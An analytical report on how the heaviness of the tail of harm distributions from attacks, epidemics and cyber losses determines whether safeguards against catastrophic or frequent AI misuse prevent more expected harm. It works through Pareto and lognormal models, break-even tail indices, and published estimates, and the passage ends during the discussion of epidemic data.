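# Heavy-tailed harm and the ranking of safeguards against AI misuse

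## Severity, tails and the comparison of safeguards

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems to do harm, such as writing scam messages with a chatbot or asking it how to grow a pathogen for a terrorist attack. Safeguards are measures that AI companies, governments and other firms take to make such harm rarer or smaller. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run software that monitors conversations for signs of weapons work, and check customers' identities. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These measures take money and staff time and hinder honest users, so nobody can have every safeguard at full strength.

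Suppose a government office has ten million dollars a year and is considering two proposals. One would pay for controls on AI help with weapons that can kill thousands or millions of people. Attacks on that scale are very rare, so in most years the money would prevent nothing. The other would pay for controls on AI help with fraud, extortion, and attacks with guns or home-made bombs. These crimes are common and each does far less harm, and the money would prevent some of them every year. In this report, a *worst-case safeguard* is a measure that mainly prevents events above a stated severity, such as a thousand deaths, and a *frequent-harm safeguard* is one that mainly prevents events below it.

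Which proposal prevents more harm depends on how much of the total harm comes from a few enormous events and how much from the many small ones. That split depends on the *severity distribution*, which gives the probabilities of different amounts of harm when a harmful event occurs.

### Expected harm

Risk analysts usually begin with a product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk from one kind of attack into four factors: how many actors try it, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The first two factors together give the number of attempts, so

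expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × mean harm per success.

Adding this up over all kinds of attack gives the total. To find AI's part in it, Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much a given level of AI capability would change that factor. *Uplift* is the increase in attackers' numbers, success or damage that AI assistance causes. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that AI can affect the number of attempts, the success rate, the harm per success, or several of these together. This distinction matters for choosing between safeguards. If AI only brings in more attackers of the same kind, harm at every level of severity becomes more frequent in the same proportion, but if it lets each attacker do more damage, the severity distribution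 changes.

The last term in the product is a mean, and very different severity distributions can have the same mean or lead to the same product. A thousand successful attacks a year that kill one person each cause a thousand expected deaths a year, and so does one kind of attack that kills a million people but succeeds on average once in a thousand years. Anterola and colleagues include a similar pair in their breakdown of cybercrime. They suppose 20 million attempts a year with ordinary malware, of which one in ten succeeds and costs the victim $20,000, for a total of $40 billion. They also suppose 700 attempts a year to break into software suppliers and so reach their customers, with the same success rate and a loss of $500 million each time, for a total of $35 billion. The two totals are nearly equal, although the losses per successful attack differ by a factor of 25,000. The numbers are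 illustrative, and Anterola and colleagues adjusted them until ten such rows added up to an external estimate of $500 billion a year.

Kinds of attack that cause the same total harm can also differ in how much harm AI adds. For a strong AI model open to the public, the same authors assume $7.2 billion of additional harm a year from ordinary malware and under $0.2 billion from attacks on suppliers.

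In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick called the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as a whole curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. For someone who cares only about expected harm, two situations with the same product are equally bad, and the curve adds nothing to that measurement. But they still need the curve to choose a safeguard, because each safeguard removes harm from a different part of it, and they need to know how much harm lies in each part.

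### Thin and heavy tails

Town populations vary far more than human heights. According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest and shortest men on record were 272 and 57 centimetres tall, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, which the Guinness Book listed as America's smallest town, had 52, a ratio of more than 150,000.

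The contrast is clearest in totals. If fifty randomly chosen men have an unusually large combined height, many of them are probably a few centimetres taller than average, because no single man could make up the difference. If fifty randomly chosen American cities have an unusually large combined population, New York is probably among them. Probability theorists call the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle. Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, prove a version of the catastrophe principle for one class of random processes. In these processes, when the average of a long run of observations is far from its true value, a single extreme input is almost certainly responsible.

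If deaths per attack are distributed like city sizes rather than heights, a few attacks kill far more people than the rest. A terrible decade is then one with a single terrible attack rather than many attacks, and an analyst who has lived only through quieter decades will underestimate the average death toll.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its upper tail eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so that single events can make up much of the total. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) uses essentially this definition and gives the Pareto and the lognormal as its two examples. Under an exponential distribution, the probability of a worse event falls by the same factor with each equal increase in severity. For example, if one event in ten kills more than 100 people, then one in a hundred kills more than 200 and one in a thousand kills more than 300.

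### The Pareto distribution, the ceiling and the tail share

In a *Pareto distribution*, or power law, the probability falls by the same factor with each multiplication of the harm:

P(harm exceeds x) = (m / x)^α, for x above m.

Here m is the smallest harm to which the formula applies, and the exponent α is the *tail index*. With α = 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times rarer. With α = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with α = 0.5 only about three times. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. Few real quantities follow the formula down to their smallest values, as Newman notes, so researchers usually fit it only above a minimum they choose themselves. *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) reports that different authors studying cities choose different minimums.

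The mean of a Pareto distribution with minimum m is αm / (α − 1) when α is greater than 1. That is twice the minimum at α = 2 and eleven times the minimum at α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Any actual list of events has a finite average, but Corral (2024) explains in *Moments of undersampled distributions* that for α below 1 this average keeps growing as events accumulate. For α between 1 and 2 the mean is finite, but estimates of it vary greatly.

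Harm has a limit, since no attack can kill more people than there are. The *ceiling* is the largest harm regarded as possible, such as the world population. Cutting the distribution off at a ceiling makes the mean finite for every α, but for a small α the mean depends heavily on where the ceiling is. With α = 0.5 and a smallest event of one death, Corral's formula for the cut-off Pareto gives a mean of about 89,000 deaths per event if the ceiling is 8 billion, and about 8,900 if it is 80 million. The choice between these ceilings changes the mean tenfold, even though no record of past events would contain anything near either one.

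For ranking safeguards the most useful quantity is the *tail share*, S: the fraction of expected harm that comes from events above a stated severity threshold t. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1 and no ceiling,

S = (t / m)^(1 − α).

Newman derives the equivalent formula for the share of wealth that the rich hold. If the threshold is a thousand times the size of the smallest event, events above it account for 0.1% of expected harm when α = 2 and about 3% when α = 1.5. When α = 1.1, they account for half, although only one event in two thousand is that large. (A ceiling at a million times the smallest event would reduce that share to a third.) When α is 1 or below and there is no ceiling, practically all the harm lies above any threshold, however high. A seemingly modest change in α can therefore move most of the expected harm from one side of the threshold to the other.

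### The lognormal alternative

A quantity is *lognormal* if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Lognormals tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together. *Zipf's Law from Scale-free Geometry* (2015) uses cities as an example. If a city's percentage growth does not depend on its size, populations drift towards a lognormal distribution, whose tail can be mistaken for a power law.

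The lognormal is also heavy-tailed, but it has no fixed tail index. Its tail gets steeper further out and eventually drops below that of every Pareto distribution, so its mean is always finite. The two can be very hard to tell apart over the range where there are data, but they can give quite different probabilities for events larger than any on record. The value of a worst-case safeguard depends largely on those probabilities. Newman advises anyone with a new set of highly skewed data to treat the power law as only one of several candidates.

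### Three ways of reporting the same tail

Researchers report the heaviness of a power-law tail in at least three ways, often using the same Greek letter for different things. The tail index α describes the probability of *exceeding* x. Newman's exponent describes the probability *density*, roughly the chance of landing close to x, and equals α + 1. Researchers in extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, often report ξ, which is 1/α.

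| Reported quantity | Relation to α | Value if α = 0.8 | Value if α = 1.4 | No finite mean when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | α | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 or less |
| Density exponent | α + 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2 or less |
| ξ | 1/α | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1 or more |

Confusing a density exponent with a tail index can reverse a conclusion. Newman gives an exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars, measured as battle deaths relative to population. This is a density exponent, so the tail index is 0.80 and, without a ceiling on intensity, the mean is infinite. A reader who took 1.80 for the tail index would wrongly conclude that the mean is finite. All figures below are tail indices, converted where necessary.

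### Harm prevented per unit of cost

The cost-effectiveness of a safeguard is the expected annual harm it prevents divided by its annual cost. A safeguard that costs ten million dollars a year and reduces expected annual deaths from 1,000 to 980 prevents two deaths per million dollars. A worst-case safeguard can only reduce the part S of total expected harm, while a frequent-harm safeguard mostly reduces the rest. As α falls, a larger share of the harm lies above the threshold, and the worst-case safeguard compares better. The *break-even tail index* is the value of α at which the two safeguards prevent equal expected harm per unit of cost. The next section shows how to calculate it.

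The harm of a biological attack is hard to compare with the harm of fraud because analysts count the first in deaths and the second in money. Economists connect the two through the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, the value is $14.2 million. This is the current figure, for a base year of 2025, in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. At this value, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to $14.2 billion a year, less than the $40 billion that Anterola and colleagues assign to ordinary malware.

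The conversion leaves out a good deal, probably more for the most severe harms. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) bases the value of safety on private decisions, such as which job to take or which product to buy, that involve small risks to one person in a society that otherwise carries on as before. Multiplying the result by a million treats the millionth death in a single catastrophe as no worse than the first, and it omits the collapse of hospitals or governments and the loss of later generations. For less severe harms such as fraud, a dollar figure omits the victims' distress and may also count money that has only changed hands as a loss. The value of safety also depends on income. The American figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. The same method would give a lower figure in a poorer country, which makes it awkward to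 apply to a pandemic that crosses borders.

Governments do not agree on whether to convert lives into money. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on the lives saved by its rules on two air pollutants, saying that its earlier valuations were too uncertain (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). Experts told the journalist Umair Irfan that this would probably favour less regulation, because the costs of compliance would still appear in dollars. Kaplan and Garrick would keep loss of life and loss of property as separate dimensions of damage. That is the more honest description, and it is enough to rank two safeguards when one does better on both. When one saves lives and the other saves money, whoever controls the budget has to decide how much money to trade for a life, and funding either safeguard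 implies a valuation even if nobody writes it down.

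## How the tail index changes the ranking of two safeguards

In a hypothetical example, 100 AI-assisted attacks a year each kill at least ten people, and their death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m = 10. A government office can buy either of two safeguards for the same price. The worst-case safeguard prevents 40% of the expected deaths in attacks that kill more than 1,000 people and has no effect on smaller attacks. The frequent-harm safeguard prevents 10% of the expected deaths in attacks that kill between ten and 1,000 people and has no effect on larger ones.

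### The break-even tail index

The office first needs the tail share, S. Write T for the severity threshold, here 1,000 deaths. A fraction (T/m)^(−α) of attacks exceed it. These follow a Pareto distribution of their own, with the same α and with T as the minimum, so for α above 1 they are T/m times as deadly as the average attack. Their share of all expected deaths is therefore

S = (T/m)^(−α) × (T/m) = (T/m)^(1−α).

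*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) derives the same formula by integration. With α = 1.5, for example, one attack in a thousand exceeds the threshold. Those attacks kill 3,000 people on average, compared with 30 across all attacks, so they account for a tenth of all deaths.

Now let w be the fraction of harm above T that the worst-case safeguard removes, and f the fraction of harm below T that the frequent-harm safeguard removes. As shares of all expected harm, the two safeguards remove wS and f(1 − S). At equal cost the worst-case safeguard wins when

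wS > f(1 − S), which means S > S* = f / (f + w).

In the example S* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. To find the break-even tail index, set the formula for S equal to S* and solve for α:

α* = 1 + ln(1/S*) / ln(T/m).

Here the two safeguards prevent the same number of deaths when the tail index is 1 + ln 5 / ln 100, or about 1.35. If the true index is lower, the worst-case safeguard prevents more deaths, and if it is higher, the frequent-harm safeguard does. The number of attacks does not appear in the formula, because doubling the attacks at every severity doubles the benefit of both safeguards.

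| α | Expected deaths a year | Tail share | Deaths prevented by the worst-case safeguard | Deaths prevented by the frequent-harm safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 63% | 2,776 | 406 |
| 1.2 | 6,000 | 40% | 955 | 361 |
| 1.3 | 4,333 | 25% | 435 | 324 |
| 1.4 | 3,500 | 16% | 222 | 295 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 10% | 120 | 270 |
| 2.0 | 2,000 | 1% | 8 | 198 |

Between the bottom row and the top, the frequent-harm safeguard's benefit only doubles, while the worst-case safeguard's grows about 350-fold. People who disagree about which to buy therefore disagree almost entirely about how much good the worst-case safeguard does. A small change in α can reverse the ranking. Attacks that kill more than 1,000 people happen about once in four years at α = 1.3 and once in six years at α = 1.4, a difference few people would notice over a decade. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities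 of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports an α of 1.4 ± 0.1 for past terrorist attacks, a range that includes the break-even value.

A simpler rule puts the dividing line at α = 1. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, explains that at this value disasters twice as severe are half as common, so every doubling of severity contributes the same expected harm. Below 1, most of the harm comes from the largest disasters, and Hanson argues that anyone willing to spend money on small disasters should be willing to spend far more on the largest. This rule compares amounts of harm, but a budget also depends on how much of that harm each safeguard can remove. If harm has no ceiling, the break-even index is always above 1, because at α = 1 practically all the harm is in the tail, and a worst-case safeguard with even a slight effect would rank higher.

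### Costs, thresholds and overlap

Safeguards rarely cost the same. If the worst-case safeguard costs c_w a year and the frequent-harm safeguard c_f, the comparison is between wS/c_w and f(1 − S)/c_f, and the break-even tail share becomes

S* = (f/c_f) / (f/c_f + w/c_w).

The formula for α* stays the same. If the worst-case safeguard costs twice as much as the other, the break-even index falls from 1.35 to 1.24. If it costs half as much, the index rises to 1.48. The office can also assume a value of α and calculate how many times more effective per dollar the worst-case safeguard would have to be. That factor is (T/m)^(α−1) − 1, which is about 3 at α = 1.3, 9 at α = 1.5 and 99 at α = 2. This form may be more useful in a meeting, since officials can often say whether a factor of 3 or 99 is believable.

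The threshold affects the break-even index as much as the price does. With the same 40% and 10%, a threshold of 10,000 deaths gives a break-even index of 1.23, and a threshold of 50 deaths gives 2.0. The lower threshold is similar to the one in the AI safety laws of California and New York, which, as Anterola and colleagues note, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. But an office cannot simply lower the threshold to 50 and keep the 40%, because the threshold has to be the severity at which the safeguard starts to work. A safeguard against engineered pathogens does nothing about a truck bomb that kills 60 people, so it would remove a much smaller fraction of the harm above 50 deaths than of the harm above 1,000.

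The example also leaves out attacks that kill fewer than ten people. Clauset and Woodard fitted their power law only to attacks that killed ten or more, which made up 994 of the 13,274 deadly attacks in the database they used. If the smaller attacks kill another 1,000 people a year and the frequent-harm safeguard prevents 10% of these deaths too, the break-even index falls to about 1.30.

So far each safeguard has worked on only one side of the threshold, but in practice a measure against common attacks may also stop some large ones. Hanson observes that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, so preventing small events may be the best way to prevent large ones. Similarly, Clauset and Woodard's power-law model gave a 46% chance of at least one attack in the next decade as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York if the world had 2,000 deadly terrorist attacks a year,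 and a 12% chance if it had 400. The model draws every attack from the same distribution, so fewer attacks automatically mean fewer enormous ones.

If the frequent-harm safeguard also removes a fraction g of the harm above T, the worst-case safeguard ranks higher only when (w − g)S > f(1 − S). With g = 10%, which represents a uniform cut in attacks of every size, the break-even index is again about 1.30. A safeguard that drives attackers from common methods to more destructive ones would have a negative g, increasing the harm above T. Hanson's example of this effect is nuclear weapons, which can discourage small wars and encourage large ones.

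### The ceiling when α is below 1

When α is 1 or less and there is no ceiling, a safeguard that removes a millionth of the harm above the threshold beats any frequent-harm safeguard at any price, because that harm is infinite. With a ceiling H, Corral gives the mean harm per event as

mean = [αm / (1 − α)] × [(H/m)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (m/H)^α].

For α = 0.6 and m = 10, the mean is about 1,490 deaths per attack if the ceiling is one million deaths and about 23,800 if it is one billion. The mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), so raising the ceiling by a factor of a thousand makes the mean about 16 times larger.

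In the example, the frequent-harm safeguard prevents about 800 deaths a year under either ceiling, since the ceiling hardly affects attacks that kill fewer than 1,000 people. The worst-case safeguard prevents about 56,000 deaths a year with the lower ceiling and 947,000 with the higher one, so at equal cost it is much the better choice under either. But if it removes only 0.2% of the harm above the threshold, which may be more realistic for a single control on a single company's model, the ranking depends on the ceiling. The worst-case safeguard then prevents about 280 deaths a year with the lower ceiling, fewer than the frequent-harm safeguard, and about 4,700 with the higher one.

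(An index of 0.6 with 100 attacks a year would mean about six attacks every year that each kill more than 1,000 people, which anyone could rule out by reading the news. With one attack a year instead of 100, there would be one on that scale about every 16 years, and the index would be much harder to reject.)

The mean death toll also depends on how the distribution approaches the ceiling. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Corral held α at 0.62 and the world population at 8 billion and tried several ways of keeping the death toll finite. A sharp cut at the world population gave a mean of 18.3 million deaths. Moving all the probability beyond the cut to an epidemic that kills everyone gave 29.9 million. A gradual decline starting at around 1% of the world population gave only 2.7 million. Corral thinks the world population is a poor upper limit, because an epidemic does not spread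 evenly through everyone alive. If so, calculations that use it as the ceiling exaggerate the value of worst-case safeguards.

Hanson makes a similar comparison for wars, with a tail index of 0.41. In one version, any disaster strong enough to kill everyone does so, and the annual chance of this is roughly one in a thousand. In the other, people differ in their ability to survive, and the annual chance that everyone dies is less than one in three million. Expected deaths differ by at most a factor of two. The choice of version therefore matters little to an office that counts only deaths, but it is crucial to one that treats extinction as worse than the deaths it involves.

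A ceiling also has some effect when α is above 1. In the main example, a ceiling of one million deaths lowers the break-even index from 1.35 to 1.33, and a ceiling of 10,000 lowers it to 1.19.

### Safeguards that work less well against larger attacks

A fixed 40% is a generous assumption for the largest attacks, because the people most able to kill millions are probably also the most able to get around a safeguard. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) assumes that spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards would reduce the harm from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of human extinction by only 1%. The paper uses the lower figure for extinction because a pathogen able to cause it would probably have been designed to defeat medical countermeasures.

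A simple way to model the decline is to let the fraction removed fall as a power of severity. At severity x above T, the safeguard removes w(x/T)^(−β) of the harm, where a larger β means a faster decline. A fall from 20% at 100,000 deaths to 1% at 7 billion corresponds to a β of about 0.27. With β = 0.25, the worst-case safeguard in the example removes 40% of the harm at 1,000 deaths, 7% at a million and 1.3% at a billion. Without a ceiling, the expected number of deaths it prevents per attack is

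w α m^α T^(1−α) / (α + β − 1),

provided that α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, the benefit is infinite. The condition follows from a rule that Newman derives: in a power law, the average of x^k is finite only if k is less than the tail index. The number of deaths prevented in an attack of size x is proportional to x^(1−β), so its average is finite only if 1 − β is less than α.

For α above 1, the decline multiplies the safeguard's benefit by (α − 1)/(α + β − 1). At α = 1.3 and β = 0.25 this factor is 55%, so the worst-case safeguard prevents about 237 deaths a year instead of 435, which is fewer than the 324 prevented by the frequent-harm safeguard. The break-even index falls from 1.35 to about 1.23. A moderate loss of effectiveness against the largest attacks therefore changes the ranking about as much as doubling the safeguard's price.

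The decline also makes the ceiling less important. At α = 0.9, expected harm is infinite without a ceiling, but the worst-case safeguard prevents a finite 3,800 deaths a year, still far more than the other safeguard's 530. At α = 0.6, the sum of α and β is only 0.85, so the office needs a ceiling again. But raising the ceiling from one million to one billion now increases the number of deaths prevented about fourfold, from 18,400 a year to 70,100, rather than 17-fold.

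Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as reducing smaller biological risks, even though the smaller attacks in their model already have a very heavy tail. Each step up their scale makes attacks about 100 times as deadly but only 10 times as rare, which corresponds to α = 0.5. The factor of 100 depends mainly on the value they give to future generations, whose loss they put at 10^16 years of life. If only the 7 billion people then alive count, with 50 years of life each, reducing the two kinds of risk is about equally cost-effective. Their power-law estimate of extinction risk then gives a cost of roughly $0.5 million to $1.4 million per year of life saved, compared with $250,000 to $2.5 million for attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people.

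### When rare and common attacks come from different processes

All the calculations above use one curve for attacks of every size. This is reasonable if large attacks are the same kind of event as small ones but do more harm. It is less reasonable if common attacks involve guns and bombs while the rarest involve a contagious pathogen, which keeps killing after the attacker has stopped. More generally, *Dragon-kings* (2012) describes how some extreme events may belong to a population of their own, rather than sharing one population and one cause with small events, as the standard power-law view assumes. A curve fitted to the smaller events would then predict these extreme events poorly.

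Mixing two populations of attacks can reverse a ranking even if each follows a Pareto distribution exactly. Suppose that half of the 100 attacks in the example have an index of 1.2 and the other half 1.6. An analyst who uses the standard method to fit a single curve to a long record of all the attacks will get an index of about 1.37. This is above the break-even value, so the fitted curve favours the frequent-harm safeguard, implying that it prevents 302 deaths a year and the worst-case safeguard 267. In fact, the worst-case safeguard prevents 511 and the frequent-harm safeguard 305. The attacks with an index of 1.2 make up half of the record but cause 93% of the harm above the threshold. Taleb and Douady prove more generally that a mixture's tail share is at least as large as the share calculated from the average index. According to *A tale of two allocations* (2026), when risks with different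 tail indices add up, those with the smallest index, and so the heaviest tail, eventually account for the whole of the far tail.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, fitted a separate curve to past terrorist attacks for each type of weapon, counting deaths and injuries together. The tail index was 1.52 for explosives and 0.5 ± 0.2 for chemical and biological weapons. The second estimate rests on only 19 attacks out of nearly 11,000, and they warn that the casualty count for the largest of these, the sarin attack in Tokyo, is too high. Taken at face value, the two curves cross at about 6,700 casualties, with explosives dominating below that point and chemical and biological weapons above it. The worst attack in the database had 5,213 casualties, so the crossing lies just beyond everything on record.

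This explains how chemical and biological weapons can look unimportant in the data and still dominate a calculation of expected harm. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that, between 1968 and 2007, each type of weapon would cause at least one attack on the scale of the 2001 attack on New York. It was 37% for explosives and only 2% for chemical and biological weapons, because attacks with them were rare enough to outweigh their heavier tail. Expected harm also depends on how much larger an attack could be. If casualties are capped at 8 billion per attack, an index of 0.5 implies about 1.7 million expected casualties from the 19 chemical and biological attacks, compared with roughly 92,000 actual casualties from 4,869 attacks with explosives. If the index is 0.7, one standard error higher, the estimate falls to about 41,000 and explosives rank higher.

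Clauset and Woodard lean towards a single process. They fitted curves to the record without the New York attack and found that an attack of that size had an 11–35% chance of occurring somewhere in the 40 years, so it was not an outlier that needed a separate explanation. This is good evidence against a separate process for attacks that kill a few thousand people, but much weaker evidence about attacks that kill millions, because the record contains none. They also point out that their estimates reflect whatever governments were already doing to prevent attacks. If those efforts mostly stopped the largest plots, the tail would be heavier without them, and an office would be wrong to cut them because the record looked reassuring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, similarly warns that losses caused by AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control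 the most extreme risks.

If the processes are separate, the office can drop the threshold and the shared tail index. Let common attacks cause C expected deaths a year, and let rare attacks occur λ times a year and kill M people on average. The worst-case safeguard removes a fraction w of the harm from rare attacks, and the frequent-harm safeguard a fraction f of the harm from common ones. At equal cost the worst-case safeguard wins when

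wλM > fC, which means λ > λ* = fC / (wM).

Suppose that the 100 common attacks have a tail index of 1.5, so that C is 3,000 deaths a year, and that a rare attack kills a million people on average. With w = 40% and f = 10% as before, the break-even rate λ* is 0.00075 a year, or about once in 1,300 years. The worst-case safeguard ranks higher if rare attacks happen more often than that. If they kill 100,000 people on average, the break-even rate is about once in 130 years.

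In this model, a heavier tail among common attacks favours the frequent-harm safeguard. If the tail index for common attacks is 1.3 instead of 1.5, C rises to 4,333, and rare attacks must happen at least once every 920 years or so for the worst-case safeguard to rank higher. With a single curve for all attacks, the same change in α favoured the worst-case safeguard. An office using a tail index estimated from shootings and bombings therefore needs to decide first whether it thinks pandemic attacks belong to the same distribution.

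A safeguard on AI systems can prevent only the harm that AI adds, so the office should apply w and f to that harm alone. Suppose rare attacks happen once in 2,000 years and kill a million people on average, which is 500 expected deaths a year. If the safeguards could act on all harm, the frequent-harm safeguard would prevent 300 deaths a year and the worst-case safeguard 200. Now suppose AI accounts for half of the deaths from rare attacks and only a tenth of the deaths from common ones. The worst-case safeguard then prevents 100 deaths a year and the frequent-harm safeguard 30.

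## How heavy the tails of past attacks, epidemics and cyber losses are

In the worked example, the two safeguards broke even at a tail index of about 1.35. To use that result, an office needs a tail index estimated from real events. Researchers' estimates for terrorist attacks, epidemics and data breaches run from about 0.3 to 1.9, on both sides of the break-even value.

### Terrorist attacks

Terrorism has the largest record. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* uses a database in which each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day. By June 2006 the database held 9,101 deadly attacks, and those that killed at least 12 people followed a power law with a tail index of 1.38 ± 0.06. Clauset and Woodard extended the record to the end of 2007 and found a tail index of 1.4 ± 0.1 for attacks that killed at least ten. Both studies fitted a power law above each of many possible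 minimum death tolls and kept the minimum that gave the closest fit to the data.

That minimum adds uncertainty of its own. When Clauset and Woodard repeated the procedure on random resamples of the attacks, about 15% gave a minimum of four or five deaths, and the average index in these was 1.21. At an index of 1.21, the worst-case safeguard in the example prevents more than twice as many deaths as its rival, but at 1.4 it prevents fewer than the rival.

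Other curves fit about as well as the power law. The 2007 paper rejected the lognormal, but a later test that compared the two directly found no significant difference. The same was true of the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power law. Clauset and Woodard therefore used all three curves to estimate the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York in 2001, which killed 2,749 people. The lognormal gave 11%, the stretched exponential 19%, and the power law 30%, or 35% when the minimum was free to vary. The power law thus makes an attack of that size about three times as likely as the lognormal does, and the ratio grows with the death toll.

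The tail index depends more on which attacks are counted than on which curve is fitted. For international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, the index is 0.93 ± 0.04. The Global Terrorism Database has 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007 and uses a broader definition that includes some massacres and crimes. Its index is 1.91 ± 0.22 above a minimum of 39 deaths, although the power law fits poorly, partly because many recorded tolls are round numbers. The international attacks therefore imply an infinite mean if there is no ceiling on deaths, while the Global Terrorism Database implies that very large attacks contribute little to the mean.

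The heaviness of the tail also varies by weapon. Counting deaths and injuries together, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found an index of 1.37 for firearms and 1.6 for knives, close to the 1.52 for explosives. Fire had a much heavier tail, with an index of 0.9 ± 0.1 from 133 attacks. Only chemical and biological weapons, at 0.5, had a heavier one. Fires and pathogens can both spread after the attacker has left, which may partly explain their heavier tails, but the samples are small.

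### Whether terrorism's tail has changed

Every estimate so far assumes that four decades of attacks came from one distribution. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch checked this by fitting a separate curve to each two-year period. The index stayed near 1 until 1997 and near 1.5 afterwards, with no trend in either period. They attribute the jump to a change in the database, which began to include many domestic attacks in 1998.

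Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, disagree. They argue that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt by changing tactics, acquiring new weapons and responding to whatever governments do. They took the highest single-day death toll in each half-year from 1968 to January 2006 and fitted the distribution that extreme-value theory predicts for such maxima. A version that could change over time fitted clearly better than a fixed one. The first important break came in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution and the siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca. In one version of the model, the tail is light before the break and has an index of about 0.7 after it. Attacks that killed more than 100 people also became more frequent, with five in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s and 17 between 2000 and 2006.

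More frequent attacks could explain some of this, because the worst attack in each half-year will usually be deadlier when there are more attacks, even if every attack still comes from the same distribution. With a tail index of 1.4, twenty times as many attacks makes the largest about eight times as deadly. Clauset and Woodard counted 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, an increase of about that size. More frequent attacks would not so easily explain a change in the tail index itself, but Mohtadi and Murshid report that the evidence for a heavier tail weakens once they leave out September 2001.

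Their forecasts also depend on whether they use raw death counts or logarithms of the counts. The fitted tail has no upper limit with raw counts but usually has one with logarithms. Across all versions, the estimated annual chance of a day with 1,000 deaths ranges from zero to 24%. They conclude that 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in a day is a credible worst case.

Mohtadi and Murshid assembled a larger record of 450 incidents involving chemical, biological and radiological weapons between 1950 and 2005. Too few had killed many people to analyze deaths usefully, so they again counted deaths and injuries together. They put the annual chance of a day with at least 1,000 casualties at 28% for these weapons and 56% for conventional ones. For at least 10,000 casualties, the chances are 8% for these weapons and 3% for conventional ones. The chances are about equal at 5,000 casualties, close to the 6,700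 at which the curves for explosives and for chemical and biological weapons crossed in the previous section. This agreement somewhat supports the crossing being real, although the two records overlap and most of the casualties from unconventional weapons survived.

### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list. Together with the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and AIDS, it accounts for 82%.

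Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that approaches a power law far out in the tail, to the 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. They estimated ξ at 1.62, which is a tail index of 0.62. The standard error is large, at 0.52, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 for ξ, or from about 0.4 to 1.7 for the tail index. The break-even index of 1.35 falls inside that interval, near its upper end. Cirillo and Taleb concede that with more data the estimated mean could turn out to be finite, but they think it is safer to treat it as infinite.

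They tested the estimate on 10,000 copies of the list in which every death toll could vary by up to 20%, and on another 10,000 with between one and seven epidemics removed at random. The tail index stayed below 1 throughout. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral objects that removing events cannot correct for events that were never on the list. The list has only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. In Spain alone, Corral found ten epidemics missing from the list that killed more than 10,000 people. Small epidemics are more likely than large ones to be missing from old chronicles, and their absence makes the tail look heavier than it was.

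(The list also gives COVID-19 a toll of 133,500, the figure for April 2020. This puts it below the threshold, so it had no influence on the estimated index. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.)

Corral mainly objects to the shape of the curve. A lognormal cut off below 1,000 deaths fits all 72 epidemics well. A power law adequately describes the 21 largest, but the lognormal fits significantly better once smaller epidemics are included. The estimated power-law index also rises with the threshold, from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal produces this kind of steady rise, while a true power law generally does not. Corral's simulated lognormal epidemics were indistinguishable from the real ones on every test that Cirillo and Taleb had used.

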